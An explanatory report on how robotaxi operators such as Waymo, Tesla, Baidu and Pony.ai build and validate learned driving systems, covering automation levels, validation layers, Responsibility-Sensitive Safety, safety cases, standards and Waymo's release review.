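# Safety assurance for robotaxis and other deployed self-driving systems that learn

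## What is a robotaxi service, and what does it mean to call one safe?

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers for hire, with software driving and nobody at the wheel. A company runs a fleet of them within a city, and people order rides through a phone app. The best-known operator, Waymo, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. In September 2026, Waymo completed about 51,000 driverless rides a day in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

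Much of the software in these cars learned to drive from examples. Engineers chose the examples and the training method but did not write the resulting behaviour rule by rule, which makes it unusually hard to show that the driving system is fit for the road.

### One ride

For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi passengers in China and took 22 rides themselves. They divided the trip into hailing, pick-up, travelling and drop-off. Hailing works much as it does with any taxi app, except that the trip must start and end inside the service area. The app shows a price and a route, and the company's dispatch software sends a car. The car often stops at a fixed pick-up point some way from the passenger's door, which several passengers disliked. The passenger unlocks the car, buckles up and starts the ride from a phone or a screen.

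On the way, most of the large services combine cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) with a detailed map. Many times a second, the software estimates what is around the car, predicts what other road users will do next, and chooses a path. When the scene is too confusing, the car can send a question to remote assistance staff, who answer it or suggest what to do. At the destination, the car finds a place to pull over, lets the passenger out and drives off to the next job, a charger or a depot. Hubbard found that nearly half of the miles in Waymo's California figures were driven without a passenger, and pedestrians share the street with empty robotaxis as well as full ones.

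Deng and He's passengers disagreed about whether all this felt safe. Some trusted the cars because they drive cautiously and obey the law, while others disliked having no control. Neither feeling is strong evidence about safety, because serious trouble is rare. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, over about 50 million miles (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). That is about one per 780,000 miles, so a passenger taking five-mile rides would take more than 150,000 of them, on average, before being in such a crash.

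### Levels of automation, and why Level 2 is a different thing

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and respond when the system alerts them to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless robotaxi, needs no human supervision within its stated conditions. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, in any conditions, but none exists.

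In a Level 2 car, the driver is expected to catch the software's mistakes, whereas a Level 4 system has to detect its own failures and bring the car to a safe stop. Improving a Level 2 system therefore doesn't necessarily make it a Level 4 one, although the numbering suggests it eventually would. Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles. That might be tolerable with an attentive driver, but a driverless fleet covering a million miles a week would make a hundred such errors a week, with nobody in the car to catch them.

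A clean Level 2 driving record reflects how the human and the software performed together, and it doesn't show how often the human had to correct the software. Level 2 also adds a danger because supervision is monotonous, as IIHS notes, and many drivers trust the system too much.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving within stated conditions. The term covers Levels 3 to 5 but not Level 2. These conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD): the places, roads, speeds, weather and times in which the ADS is designed to drive. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) puts the ODD in the product definition, the agreement between the people who decide what the product is for and the people who build it. A safety claim has no clear meaning without an ODD, because a car may be excellent on dry city streets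 at 30 miles an hour while its performance on a snowy motorway is unknown.

Operators often redraw these limits. Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of extra coverage within one week in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). An ODD can also shrink. The safety integrity framework allows for switching the system off temporarily on stretches of road where experience shows too much risk.

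Rider-only driving means driving on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. Despite the name, it includes miles driven with no passengers. It excludes miles with a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel and can intervene, because those miles have the same flaw as a Level 2 record. Waymo had driven 170.7 million rider-only miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

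### Who runs these services

The operators count different things, so their figures are hard to compare. Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities at the start of September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). By late October, the blog post *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026) reported 15 metropolitan areas and the fleet size in the table below.

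Apollo Go, the robotaxi arm of the Chinese search company Baidu, reports a "footprint" of 30 cities. That includes London and Hong Kong, where it is only testing, as well as Shenzhen and Dubai, where it runs driverless services (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). According to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, many cars stopped at once in late March in Wuhan, Apollo Go's showcase city. The company then suspended commercial rides there, and service had only partly recovered by November. The figure of 250,000 rides a week is probably a year old. It appeared in October 2026 in 钛媒体's *萝卜快跑周单25万，开始跟网约车抢生意了？*, next to a total of 17 million rides, but Deng and He give that same total for November 2025.

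Pony.ai's count comes from its results announcement, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (小马智行, 2026). WeRide's comes from *小马智行* (虎嗅网, 2026) and covers its whole fleet, and WeRide also builds driverless buses and street sweepers. Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not determine whether that figure includes supervised driving. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals.

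Current fleet and ride figures are harder to find for Zoox, which Amazon owns, and for Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to partners such as Uber and Nissan.

| Operator | Where | Vehicles | Rides per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 US metropolitan areas (October 2026) | about 4,000 to 4,500 | about 357,000 in California alone (September 2026) |
| Baidu Apollo Go | 30 cities, some only for testing (October 2026) | – | over 250,000 (probably autumn 2025) |
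| Pony.ai | target of 20 cities by the end of 2026 | 2,768 (September 2026) | – |
| WeRide | over 60 cities in 13 countries (July 2026) | over 1,800, whole fleet | – |
| Tesla | Cybercabs in Austin and Dallas; Miami due on 10 December 2026 | – | – |
| Zoox | Las Vegas and San Francisco (2025) | – | – |
| Wayve and partners | London trials planned with Uber (2025) | – | – |

Nearly every row is missing driverless mileage, the most important number for safety purposes. US companies must report crashes, but they do not have to report how many miles they drove or whether a human was at the wheel. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for the other companies.

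### Why the usual way of checking software fails

Engineers who build safety-critical machines have long used the V-model. They write requirements down the left arm of the V, from the whole vehicle to single components, then work up the right arm, testing each piece against its requirement. For example, a brake controller must apply full pressure within a set number of milliseconds of a given pedal signal. An inspector can trace that requirement to the lines of code that meet it and to the test that checks them. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) is one attempt to extend this scheme to learned components, which fit it badly.

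The trouble starts with the specification. A learned driver consists largely of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the output scores well. None of those weights is the rule for giving way to a cyclist. Nor can an inspector use human driving as the missing specification. Pony.ai says that training on human driving gives its software only basic skills, and that the software then practises by trial and error in simulation to get past the limits of the human data. An inspector can and should still test whether the car gives way to cyclists, but cannot tell from the weights why it does so, and therefore cannot tell how far the good behaviour extends.

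Retraining makes this worse. An engineer who repairs a conventional program's left-turn code can show that the parking code stayed the same. Retraining can shift weights throughout a network, so a new version may handle roadworks better and do worse at something that nobody thought to recheck. Test results for the old version are then only partial evidence about the new one. (How a company decides that a new version is ready, and how it sets out that argument in a safety case, is a subject in itself.)

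The range of possible inputs is also too large to test exhaustively. Suppose thirty features were enough to describe a street scene, including the weather, the light, the position of each nearby car and the age of the nearest pedestrian, and each took only five values. That gives 5³⁰ combinations, or about 10²¹. A simulator that ran a million of them every second would need roughly 30 million years. Real camera images contain far more detail, and any list of features would leave out some hazards, such as a mattress lying in the road. Hand-written driving software would face the same range of inputs, but an engineer could at least read its rules and reason about untested cases.

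Engineers who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, could always produce more test results, but they had no agreed way to tell when they had enough. None of them reported a solution that works in general.

### What "safe" means here

*Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that some risk remains even when an ADS behaves exactly as intended, because it drives among people who make mistakes. The industry therefore defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning that the people responsible for the decision judge the remaining risk acceptable. Risk here combines how often harm happens with how bad it is. Somebody has to choose the risk acceptance criterion, the standard that separates reasonable from unreasonable risk.

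A common choice is positive risk balance, which requires that using the ADS reduces risk on average. The safety integrity framework makes this precise by comparing rates at each level of injury:

rate of injuries at level *k* or worse with the ADS < the same rate with human drivers, for every level *k*

A system that prevented a hundred slight injuries but caused one extra death would fail, even though it reduced the total number of injuries, because the requirement applies "for every level" of severity.

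A system could in principle pass the comparison with human drivers while making the streets safer for its passengers and more dangerous for cyclists, because the rates are averages over everybody. The result also depends on which human drivers are in the comparison and where they were driving. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) examined two important regulations, UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426. Both treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline. But only the EU regulation ties the criteria to the system's own ODD, and the review finds it unclear how either would deal in practice with anything beyond net accident statistics. An engineer in *In the Driver's Seat* called the choice of an acceptable level of risk partly ethical, legal and organisational. That seems right, so no amount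 of test data can settle the choice alone.

### Predictions and observations, events and averages

Before a company removes the human driver, it can only predict how rider-only driving will go. Engineers base the prediction on how the system behaved in other circumstances, such as simulation, track tests and miles with a safety driver. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model*, Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predicted values until deployment. Once the service is running, the company can check the prediction against the crashes and miles it records.

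Observations are the better evidence, but they cover only the software versions that were driving and the places where they drove. Waymo drove its 170.7 million miles in four metropolitan areas and now operates in 15. Applying that record to a new city or a retrained version of the software is a prediction. Results do differ by place. IIHS found a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco.

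Single events and averages also have different uses in judging safety. One crash can reveal a defect that every car in the fleet shares, and the company may need to repair it the same day, but one crash is almost no evidence of whether the fleet is safer than human drivers. A fleet with a low average crash rate can still have a serious defect that appears in some rare situation. US regulators set up the federal crash database mainly to track defects and enforce recalls, so it is poorly suited to measuring averages, but researchers have to use it for that anyway. Of the 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged that IIHS examined, only 22% were of a kind that people would probably have reported to the police.

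Cars that run the same software or depend on the same network can also all fail at the same time, which human drivers rarely do. The Wuhan stoppage took many cars out of service at once, and the fleet's rate of injuries per million miles could have looked excellent the day before.

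## How does a learned driver work, and what checks its decisions?

Whether a flaw in a robotaxi's software leads to a crash depends partly on how the software chooses a path and partly on whether anything else in the car can reject that path in time. Waymo's December 2025 blog post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, is the fullest public account of a system that chooses and checks paths. It explains how the parts fit together but gives no error rate for any of them.

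### From sensor data to a path

Waymo once divided the driving task among many specialised programs, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for reading traffic lights. It now uses a few large neural networks, which it calls the Waymo Foundation Model.

The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a human-readable list of objects, such as a cyclist with a certain position and speed. It also produces embeddings, which are long strings of numbers whose meaning is learned in training. Embeddings can carry details that a programmer might not think to record, such as a pedestrian's turned head. Waymo hasn't explained how its embeddings work, but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an independent analysis, suggests that they resemble those in a research system that Waymo published in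 2024.

A vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, runs alongside the encoder. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then on driving data. It is meant for rare scenes that call for general knowledge. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. According to Waymo's August 2026 post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, such models are too slow to control a car and judge positions poorly. A car moving at 34 mph travels about 15 metres for every second a model spends on an answer. The encoder therefore handles situations that need a fast response, such as a child running out from behind a parked van.

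Both networks feed the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories (paths with times attached) for the Waymo car. Prediction and planning are hard to separate, because a driver in the next lane may make room only if the Waymo car starts to move over. In the slides *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke presents a research model called MotionLM as one way to handle this. It divides movement into small steps and predicts the next steps of several road users together, much as a language model predicts the next word in a conversation. Waymo doesn't say in its posts whether the decoder in its cars works this way.

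Waymo trains the three networks together. When the decoder predicts the wrong action for a recorded scene, the training process sends an error signal back through the decoder into the other two networks and adjusts the weights in all three. The encoder learns to pass on information that improves the decoder's predictions. Engineers can still test the encoder separately by comparing its object list with what was in the scene.

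### Teachers, students and the critic

The full-sized models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" to reproduce its behavior, a process called distillation. The student drives the car, but it is a different network, so safety tests on the teacher don't establish how the student will behave.

A known weakness of copying good driving is that recordings mostly show the positions skilled drivers get into. If a student drifts slightly out of its lane, the recordings barely cover its situation, and its next error may be larger. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes one remedy, in which the student drives in simulation and the teacher supplies the right path from wherever the student ends up. The student then learns to recover from its own mistakes.

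In reinforcement learning, the model tries out actions in simulation, receives rewards or penalties, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. *DriveZero* (2026), a research project unconnected with Waymo's fleet, trained a teacher model in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 graphics processors. The teacher worked from structured descriptions of the scene instead of camera images. Its reward combined serious safety events, reaching the destination and softer measures of driving quality. The researchers then transferred the teacher's behaviour to a student model that had only cameras.

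At Waymo, another learned model, the Critic, does much of the scoring. It rates the driver's actions in simulation during reinforcement learning, and it also searches records of real trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives to that driving and uses them as training data. It tests the retrained driver in simulation and puts it through a safety review before release. The simulation results depend on how realistic the simulator is.

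Training can only make the driver as good as the Critic's judgement. If the Critic gives top scores for passing cyclists too closely, training will reinforce close passes. Waymo acknowledges that, without a discerning Critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework." Yet Waymo builds the Critic and the driver from the same foundation model, so a gap in that model could affect both. Complaints from riders and residents, and engineers' reviews of difficult cases, add information from outside the model. Elluswamy (2026) says in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that Tesla can use either a model or explicit collision checks to penalise collisions in its simulator. An explicit check of whether two vehicles overlap has no learned blind spot, although it covers only a small part of good driving.

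### The validation layer

Robotaxis carry backup hardware, but it does little to prevent bad decisions. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the car's computer to two engines, either of which can take over if the other fails. This redundancy protects passengers if a chip breaks. But if both halves run the same network on the same sensor data, both will compute the same bad path. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) distinguishes functional safety, which concerns equipment failures, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car's decisions are safe when all the equipment works.

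Waymo uses a separate onboard validation layer to check every trajectory the learned driver proposes. According to Waymo, the layer compares each trajectory with fixed physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision.

To do this, the layer needs something to compare the trajectory with. Suppose a trajectory puts the car 20 metres ahead in 1.5 seconds. If the encoder has listed a cyclist with a position and a speed, the layer can work out roughly where the cyclist will be then and reject the trajectory if the car and cyclist would overlap. A listed stop line and red light allow a similar check. An embedding might also represent the cyclist, but across hundreds of numbers that no simple rule could interpret. This is partly why Waymo keeps the readable outputs alongside the embeddings.

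In the two posts that describe the layer, Waymo doesn't list the limits or report how often the layer rejects a trajectory or makes a wrong decision. Waymo also doesn't explain what the car does after a rejection, which matters because a sudden stop in a fast lane is a hazard too. It is unclear whether the layer interprets the sensor data itself, but it probably depends at least partly on the driver, since the World Decoder's outputs include signals for validating trajectories.

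Waymo also describes the layer as "AI-based" and says that it uses reinforcement learning. The limits may be fixed arithmetic, but learned models may supply the numbers that go into it, so the layer may not be fully independent of the driver. As an invented example, if the driver proposes one dangerous path every 10,000 miles and the layer misses one in 1,000 of them, a dangerous path gets through once every 10 million miles, provided the two fail independently. But if a tenth of the dangerous paths arise because neither component has registered an object, all of those get through. That makes at least one every 100,000 miles, a hundred times as many. In that case, safety depends far more on the layer's accuracy when the driver is wrong than on its average accuracy.

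Two learned components are more likely to fail separately if engineers train them on different data or for different goals, or give them different sensors. *Independent trajectory validation system for vehicles* (Danford, 2022), a patent, describes an independent system that uses data from its own sensor to check the path planned by the primary computer. Waymo's posts don't give the share of the driver's dangerous proposals that its validation layer catches. Waymo could support its claim of independence by publishing that share, measured on failures that its engineers had not used to develop the layer.

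### An explicit check, worked through

Outsiders can inspect the rules of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, but not Waymo's. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for avoiding crashes that would be the car's fault. The rules cover hitting a car from behind, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive action. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives an example of evasive action. When an object suddenly appears in the road, the car must swerve, even across a lane line, if it can do so without causing another crash.

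The simplest rule sets the minimum gap to the car in front:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. Here *v* is the car's own speed, *u* is the speed of the car in front, *ρ* is the reaction time, and *a* is the hardest the car might accelerate during that time. The car then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car in front is assumed to brake no harder than *B*. If both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 3 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the terms are as follows.

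| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *vρ* | travel at the starting speed during the reaction time | 7.5 m |
| ½*aρ*² | extra travel if the car is accelerating | 0.375 m |
| (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* | braking distance from the resulting 16.5 m/s | 34.03 m |
| *u*² / 2*B* | braking distance of the car in front, subtracted | 14.06 m |
| *d* | minimum gap | about 27.8 m |

If the gap falls below *d*, the car must start braking at *b* or harder within its reaction time, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Since *d* is the distance this manoeuvre needs in the worst case, the car can't hit the one in front, and the same argument applies each time the gap shrinks. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this for movement along a lane, made with theorem-proving software.

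The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If ice cuts the car's own braking to 2 m/s² while the car in front still has grip, the required gap grows from 27.8 to 61.9 metres. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that few people would want to use a car that assumed the worst about everybody's brakes and tyres everywhere. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the assumed values, because these determine what drivers may reasonably expect of each other.

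Koopman and colleagues also found an error in the formula. If the brakes in the example are swapped, so that the car behind can brake at 8 m/s² and the car in front at only 4, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. In fact the car behind needs about 2.4 metres, because it may still be speeding up during its reaction time while the car in front is already slowing down. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it misses a collision that happens while they are still braking. The original proof had assumed that the car behind has the weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues could find and correct this error because the rule was public.

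No version of the formula protects against an object the car hasn't perceived, because the car can't calculate a gap to a lorry it has missed. A wrong measurement can be just as dangerous. If the sensors report a 25-metre gap as 30 metres, it will pass the 27.8-metre test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundant sensing to address this problem, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support a target of one death per billion hours. But that calculation depends on the subsystems failing independently, and Koopman and colleagues warn that sensor failures can be correlated. Mobileye's explicit rule therefore has the same difficulty as Waymo's learned layer.

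### The dispute over end-to-end models

An end-to-end model is one neural network trained to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, argues that dividing the job among modules loses information at every boundary between them. In one of Elluswamy's examples, a large puddle lies beside an oncoming lane, so a rule to avoid puddles conflicts with a rule to stay out of that lane. The right choice depends on the traffic and on how far ahead the view is clear. In another example, a Tesla waits for chickens to cross the road. The movement of their legs shows whether they mean to cross, but it wouldn't make sense to write a detector just for chicken legs. A single network can carry such cues from the image to the steering. Its response time is also predictable, and Tesla's network sends the car 36 commands a second.

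Elluswamy concedes that this is hard to learn. He estimates that the network takes in about two billion small pieces of data and outputs two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. The network can easily learn accidental correlations. To correct them, Tesla relies on its large fleet of customers' cars, which supplies many examples of rare events.

Wayve, a London company, similarly argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities and conditions. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, contrasts this approach with "classical robotics," in which developers divide driving into components and engineer most of them by hand.

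Waymo replies that one opaque network is too hard to validate. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, says that even the best models still hallucinate and that pure end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Published results for Waymo's own end-to-end research model, EMMA, give this some support, because the model had weak spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. But EMMA dates from 2024, so its weaknesses are little evidence of what Tesla or Wayve can build now. Axios also notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in strict standards, because it has the longest record to show that it meets them.

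The companies' designs differ less than this argument suggests. As Understanding AI points out, Waymo also trains its network end to end, in the sense that error signals travel back through the whole network. Wayve's diagram of its own system includes a "safety expert sub-system", though Understanding AI could find no details of what it does. Tesla's network also has readable outputs. *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (天天值得买, 2026), a Chinese account of Elluswamy's June talk, lists occupied space, road users, traffic signals, road edges and reasons stated in ordinary language.

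The more important difference may be what a company does with such outputs. Elluswamy says Tesla can detach the reasoning when the car is driving and use it only for debugging. That helps an engineer find a fault afterwards, but it can't stop the car from following a bad path. Even if a live readout correctly showed a pedestrian, the car could still steer towards them unless another component compared the readout with the steering command. Elluswamy's February talk mentions no onboard component that can overrule the network, though Tesla may have one. Running the same network through the same scenarios with and without a checker would be a useful test, but none of the three companies supports its position with such a result in these statements.

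### Cameras alone, or lidar and radar too

Tesla's robotaxis rely mainly on cameras, while Waymo's newest system combines 13 cameras with lidar and radar. Lidar measures shape and distance precisely, and radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Thirumalai says that when Waymo trained its models, they perceived far more with all three types of sensor than with any of them removed.

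Elluswamy regards driving with cameras alone as a problem of intelligence. He argues that people drive with their eyes, so images must contain enough information, and the software has to extract it. He thinks engineers added other sensors years ago because the software of the time was too weak. In Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, he adds that cameras alone can make autonomy affordable as well as safe. The comparison with people shows that vision is enough to drive about as well as a person, but it leaves open whether today's networks extract as much from cameras as people do from their eyes, and whether cameras are enough for a system meant to be much safer than people. Tesla's published safety data are too limited to settle either question.

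In October 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the Austin service was closing at 11 pm because the cars had trouble detecting pets at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. When the service opened in June 2025, it took requests until midnight. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, argues that lidar would solve the problem because it supplies its own light. Lidar would probably help, though a kitten is a small target for any sensor. Closing early is a reasonable precaution in the meantime, since it narrows the ODD to conditions the cars can handle.

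Waymo and Tesla now differ less in their approach to maps. Waymo uses detailed maps as a kind of memory, which helps when the sensors have a poor view, and relies on live sensing for anything new, such as a temporary stop sign. Musk used to call map-dependent driving brittle. But in October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* that Tesla is building its own maps to fix errors with speed limits and parking.

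The choice of sensors also affects how well one component can check another. Darkness or glare can degrade several cameras at once, so a checker that uses only cameras may miss the same animal that the learned driver misses. Lidar works on a different physical principle, so it could detect what the cameras miss. But Waymo feeds camera, lidar and radar data into one learned encoder. If the encoder wrongly discards a lidar reading, a validation layer that relies on the encoder's object list won't receive it.

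## How does a company decide that a new version is ready?

Each time Waymo retrains its driving software, it has to decide again whether the software is safe enough for public roads. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company carries out the same review before it releases a safety-relevant software update, moves into a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The industry has no agreed way to make this decision, as Waymo acknowledges, but several companies set out their reasons in the same form, called a safety case.

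### A safety case in miniature

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its authors start with a broad claim and break it into narrower ones, until each is narrow enough to support with something concrete, such as a test result. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, give a small example about driverless trucks whose ODD excludes heavy snow. A simplified version, with invented evidence, looks like this:

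- Top claim: the truck creates no unreasonable risk if it runs into heavy snow.
- Sub-claim 1: the truck recognises heavy snow. Evidence: it did so in 990 of 1,000 recorded snowstorms.
- Sub-claim 2: once it has recognised heavy snow, the truck stops in a safe place. Evidence: it did so in all 500 trials on a test track.

Suppose a reviewer notices that all 1,000 recordings date from the daytime, although the truck also drives at night. Safety engineers call a fact like this a defeater. The test result is still correct, but it is weak evidence for sub-claim 1 at night. The top claim then fails too, because a truck can't respond to snow it hasn't recognised, however well it stops. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, explain that a company must either answer a defeater or explicitly accept the remaining risk. Here,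 the company could collect recordings at night, or keep the trucks parked on winter nights until it has them.

Engineers also need to maintain the safety argument after launch. Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often the trucks fail to detect snow. If the rate exceeds a threshold, engineers look for the cause. They may find that they set the threshold badly, or that they need to change the sensors or narrow the ODD.

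Real safety cases are much larger. Aurora (2022), which develops self-driving trucks, counted about 200 claims in its safety case for driving with an operator aboard and almost 500 in the one for driving without. Aurora's *Safety case framework development and tailoring* divides the evidence for such claims into product evidence, which includes test results, and process evidence, which shows that staff produced those results with enough rigour and independence. In the snow example, a record of how engineers had selected the recordings might have revealed the daytime gap before a reviewer found it by chance.

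Authors can also go wrong by collecting evidence first and then writing an argument to fit it. Loba and colleagues warn that this bias has contributed to serious accidents, and they cite the inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230. They want engineers to develop the argument alongside the system from the start, so that they find any missing evidence while the design can still change.

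### What the standards contribute

Five published standards bear on the safety case of a self-driving vehicle, and the snow example helps to show how they divide the work:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that loses power in a snowstorm.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera that can't tell snow from fog. It also defines a validation target, the value a company uses to argue that it has met its criterion for acceptable risk.
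- ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles, including the quality and coverage of training and test data. The missing night recordings would be a problem of this kind.
- ISO/TS 5083 combines the principles of the other ISO documents into one framework for Level 3 and Level 4 systems.
- UL 4600 concerns the safety case itself. In the definition that Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) quote in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, the argument has to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The standard also provides for indicators that test claims in service, such as the rate of missed snow.

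Following these standards doesn't settle whether a learned driver is safe. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Wayve, think it is hard to justify an end-to-end system by standards alone, because the field lacks validated standards for such new technology. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen give standards more weight. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they point out that a company must launch long before it has driven enough miles to measure its rate of fatal crashes. Other safety-critical industries use standards to justify confidence during that period, but the United States has never required carmakers to follow their own industry's safety standards.

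### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo keeps its safety case separate from its decision about each release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes a readiness review that judges each release candidate against twelve criteria. A release candidate is a particular combination of software, hardware and vehicle, and the review considers it together with the operational design domain (ODD), locations and size of the planned deployment. The safety case argues that this review is a sound way to decide, so a serious flaw in the safety case would cast doubt on every release.

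| Group | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Process | System safety | whether engineers have analysed the causes of each hazard and added safeguards where the risk exceeds a target |
| Process | Cybersecurity | how hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Process | Verification and validation | whether the system passes a measurable test for each written requirement, and how much risk any failure carries |
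| Process | Conservative severity estimates | whether engineers have dealt with known bugs, assuming the worst plausible harm from each |
| Process | Risk management | whether staff have reviewed every risk that stays above "very low" and are resolving it on time |
| Predicted behaviour | Collision avoidance testing | how well the driver avoids crashes when somebody else creates the danger |
| Predicted behaviour | Predicted collision risk | expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with a human benchmark |
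| Predicted behaviour | Impeded progress | how often the car stops or slows improperly, or gets stranded |
| Predicted behaviour | Rules of the road | how well the driver obeys traffic law, in tests and on the road |
| Predicted behaviour | Vulnerable road users | how the car behaves around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Predicted behaviour | High severity | how the driver handles situations that could cause serious injury, and how many of them the tests cover |
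| Field monitoring | Field safety | new risks that appear in service, and whether they call for suspending some or all of it |

Several of the process criteria measure whether staff have finished a task. A team can complete every analysis on its list and still miss a hazard that nobody thought to include. The team has another chance to find that hazard when it applies the behavioural criteria, which are based on how the car drives.

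In collision avoidance testing, Waymo compares its driver with a behavioural benchmark, such as NIEON, its model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. Each group of scenarios has a minimum passing score, so the Waymo driver can pass even if it does worse than the benchmark in some scenarios.

Waymo predicts crash rates by combining real crashes and near misses with simulations of what might have happened. Some of these data come from earlier software versions that Waymo considers similar enough to be relevant, though similarity is hard to judge after retraining. Waymo also compares each release with its predecessors to see whether anything has become worse.

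The high severity criterion includes an estimate of the kinds of dangerous situation that engineers haven't yet found, based on how quickly they are discovering new ones. If they keep finding new kinds every week, many probably remain undiscovered, and a good score on the known ones is less reassuring.

For the criterion on vulnerable road users, reviewers collect the notable events found under all the other criteria that involved people outside cars, and judge them together. Their judgment is qualitative, although it draws on measured crash rates and test scores.

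### Who decides, and what they can decide

Three groups at Waymo take part in the decision. Each evaluation method has an owner, who understands it in detail, proposes targets for it and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reads these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then makes the final decision and is accountable for it.

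The board also approves the targets before each round of evaluation begins, which makes it harder to relax them for a release that has just missed them. Waymo can still revise the targets for later rounds.

Favarò and colleagues list four ways the Safety Board can limit the risk of a release it approves. It can leave a difficult condition, such as dense fog, out of the ODD. It can also introduce the release to the fleet in stages, cap the number of miles the fleet may drive, and divide those miles among cities. Dividing the miles is useful because conditions allowed by the same ODD can be more common in some cities than in others. For example, Waymo might permit driving in a certain range of rainfall everywhere, but one city may get far more of that rain than another.

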